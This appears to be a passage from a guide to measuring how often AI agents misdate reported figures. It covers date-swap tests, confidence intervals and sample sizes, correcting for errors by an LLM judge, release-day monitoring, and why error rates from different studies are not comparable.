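The team collects pairs of documents that would lead to different answers, such as the jobs reports of September 4 and October 2. It then gives the agent both reports, with their release dates as the collection dates, and asks for the latest payroll figure as of October 5.

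| | September 4 report | October 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | Collected October 6 | Collected October 5 |
| Arrangement B | Collected October 5 | Collected October 6 |

The right answer is 29,000 for September in both arrangements. The team runs each arrangement twice, once with the reports in each order, and adds a version without collection dates to see how the agent does normally. The team should also repeat some runs with nothing changed, because some agents occasionally give different answers to the same input.

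The useful result is the number of questions that the agent answers correctly in only one arrangement. If collection dates have no effect, each arrangement should account for about half of these questions. With ten such questions, chance alone would produce a split of nine to one or more uneven, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time.

If the tool trace shows the model never receives collection dates, the team can skip this audit. The team can still swap other dates the model sees, such as a page's last-modified time.

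### What six errors in 200 can show

Suppose an agent misdates 6 of 200 answers, or 3 percent. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, it runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent.

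The team can reasonably conclude that the true error rate on such questions is above 1 percent, but it can't tell whether the rate is closer to 2 percent or 5. Even with no errors in 200 questions, the interval would still reach 1.9 percent.

Now suppose a new version of the agent misdates 2 of 200 answers, or 1 percent. This looks like a large improvement, but if the two versions were equally good, their eight errors would split at least as unevenly as six to two more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 3 percent to 1 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

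7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.02² ≈ 765 questions.

Giving both versions the same questions can lower this number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

Testing one agent against a fixed limit of 1 percent takes fewer questions. With 400 questions, the team could reject the agent if it made nine or more errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would fail this test about 2 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 3 percent would fail about 85 percent of the time.

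All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Ten runs of 20 questions also produce 200 answers, but an agent that misreads a report once will probably misread it again. The effective number of answers is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 36, and the interval around 3 percent widens to between 0.6 and 14 percent. Several questions about one report can be correlated in the same way.

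Repeated runs are still worthwhile because they find occasional errors. If an agent misdates a certain figure in one run out of five, a single run has a 20 percent chance of catching the error and five runs have a 67 percent chance. The team should use many different questions to estimate the overall error rate and repeat a smaller set to see how stable the answers are.

### Errors by the scoring model

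Code can score answers that arrive in fixed fields, but free text usually needs a language model as the judge. In a manual check of 130 responses, the judge that Kim and colleagues used had scored the dates correctly 91.1 percent of the time. One of its faults was failing to match "April 1993" with 1993-04-28. GPT-4o reached 95.5 percent, but the researchers didn't use it as the judge because it was also one of the models being tested.

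A judge that is wrong 9 percent of the time can swamp a true error rate of 3 percent. Suppose it catches 91 percent of misdated answers and wrongly flags 9 percent of the others. It will then flag

0.03 × 0.91 + 0.97 × 0.09 = 11.5 percent

of all answers, and about three quarters of those flags will be false. If the team knows the share of real errors the judge catches, *s*, and the share of good answers it wrongly flags, *f*, it can estimate the true rate as

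(flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.115 − 0.09) / (0.91 − 0.09), or about 3 percent. To find *s* and *f*, a person has to check a sample that contains both misdated and correct answers, because a sample of errors alone can make a poor judge look good. When Sobhani and colleagues asked models to spot altered statements from memory, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 92.2 percent of the altered statements but also 74.7 percent of the accurate ones.

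With only a few hundred answers, it is simpler to have a person review every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

### Monitoring answers on release days

A test before launch can't catch a database that updates late or a search engine that keeps serving last month's report. These faults are most likely to appear just after new data is released, so a team can schedule a fixed set of questions around each release. For the October 2 jobs report, the team could ask the agent for the latest payroll growth at 8:25, 8:35 and 9:30 a.m. and again the next day. The answers would show how long the agent took to switch from August's figure to September's, and whether it ever presented the August figure as September's.

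The team should also check answers the agent gave to real users. Code can scan all of them and flag figures that match a prior period, while a person reviews a random sample that includes unflagged answers. Saving the pages the agent used matters more here than in a prepared test, because a publisher may replace them before anyone checks the answers.

Taking extra samples on release days is sensible, but the team then has to weight the results. Suppose 10 percent of questions arrive on release days, and the agent misdates 12 percent of its answers on those days and 2 percent on other days. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 percent. If half the sample comes from release days and the team doesn't weight the results, it will estimate 7 percent.

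Publishers of statistics can monitor AI tools too. Iwugo's *Look Before You Leap* describes a project at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis to help AI tools interpret and present its public data properly. An agency knows its release times and revisions, so it is well placed to write the test questions.

### Why rates from different tests don't combine

Published studies report similar-looking percentages that aren't comparable, because each study counted a different mistake in a different set of answers. In Kim and Huang's test on company accounts, period confusion affected 5.8 percent of the best agent's answers. In Kim and colleagues' test on Wikipedia questions, 21.7 percent of answers were right but had a wrong or missing date. In Sobhani and colleagues' study, 10 percent of answers had the right meaning but the wrong date when models had the complete documents. The average of the three,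 12.5 percent, does not describe any system.

Even with identical scoring, the mix of questions can change the result. For example, an agent might misdate 2 percent of figures for calendar years and 20 percent of figures for fiscal years that differ from the calendar year. Its error rate would be 3.8 percent on a test where a tenth of the questions involve those fiscal years, and 11 percent on a test where half do.

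The tools a model uses also affect its accuracy. On multi-step questions, Kim and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia passages from a search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.3 to 89.9 percent but cut GPT-4's from 67.2 to 35.4 percent. A team that wants to know whether its agent is improving should keep the questions, scoring and tools the same between tests, and report results separately for each type of question.
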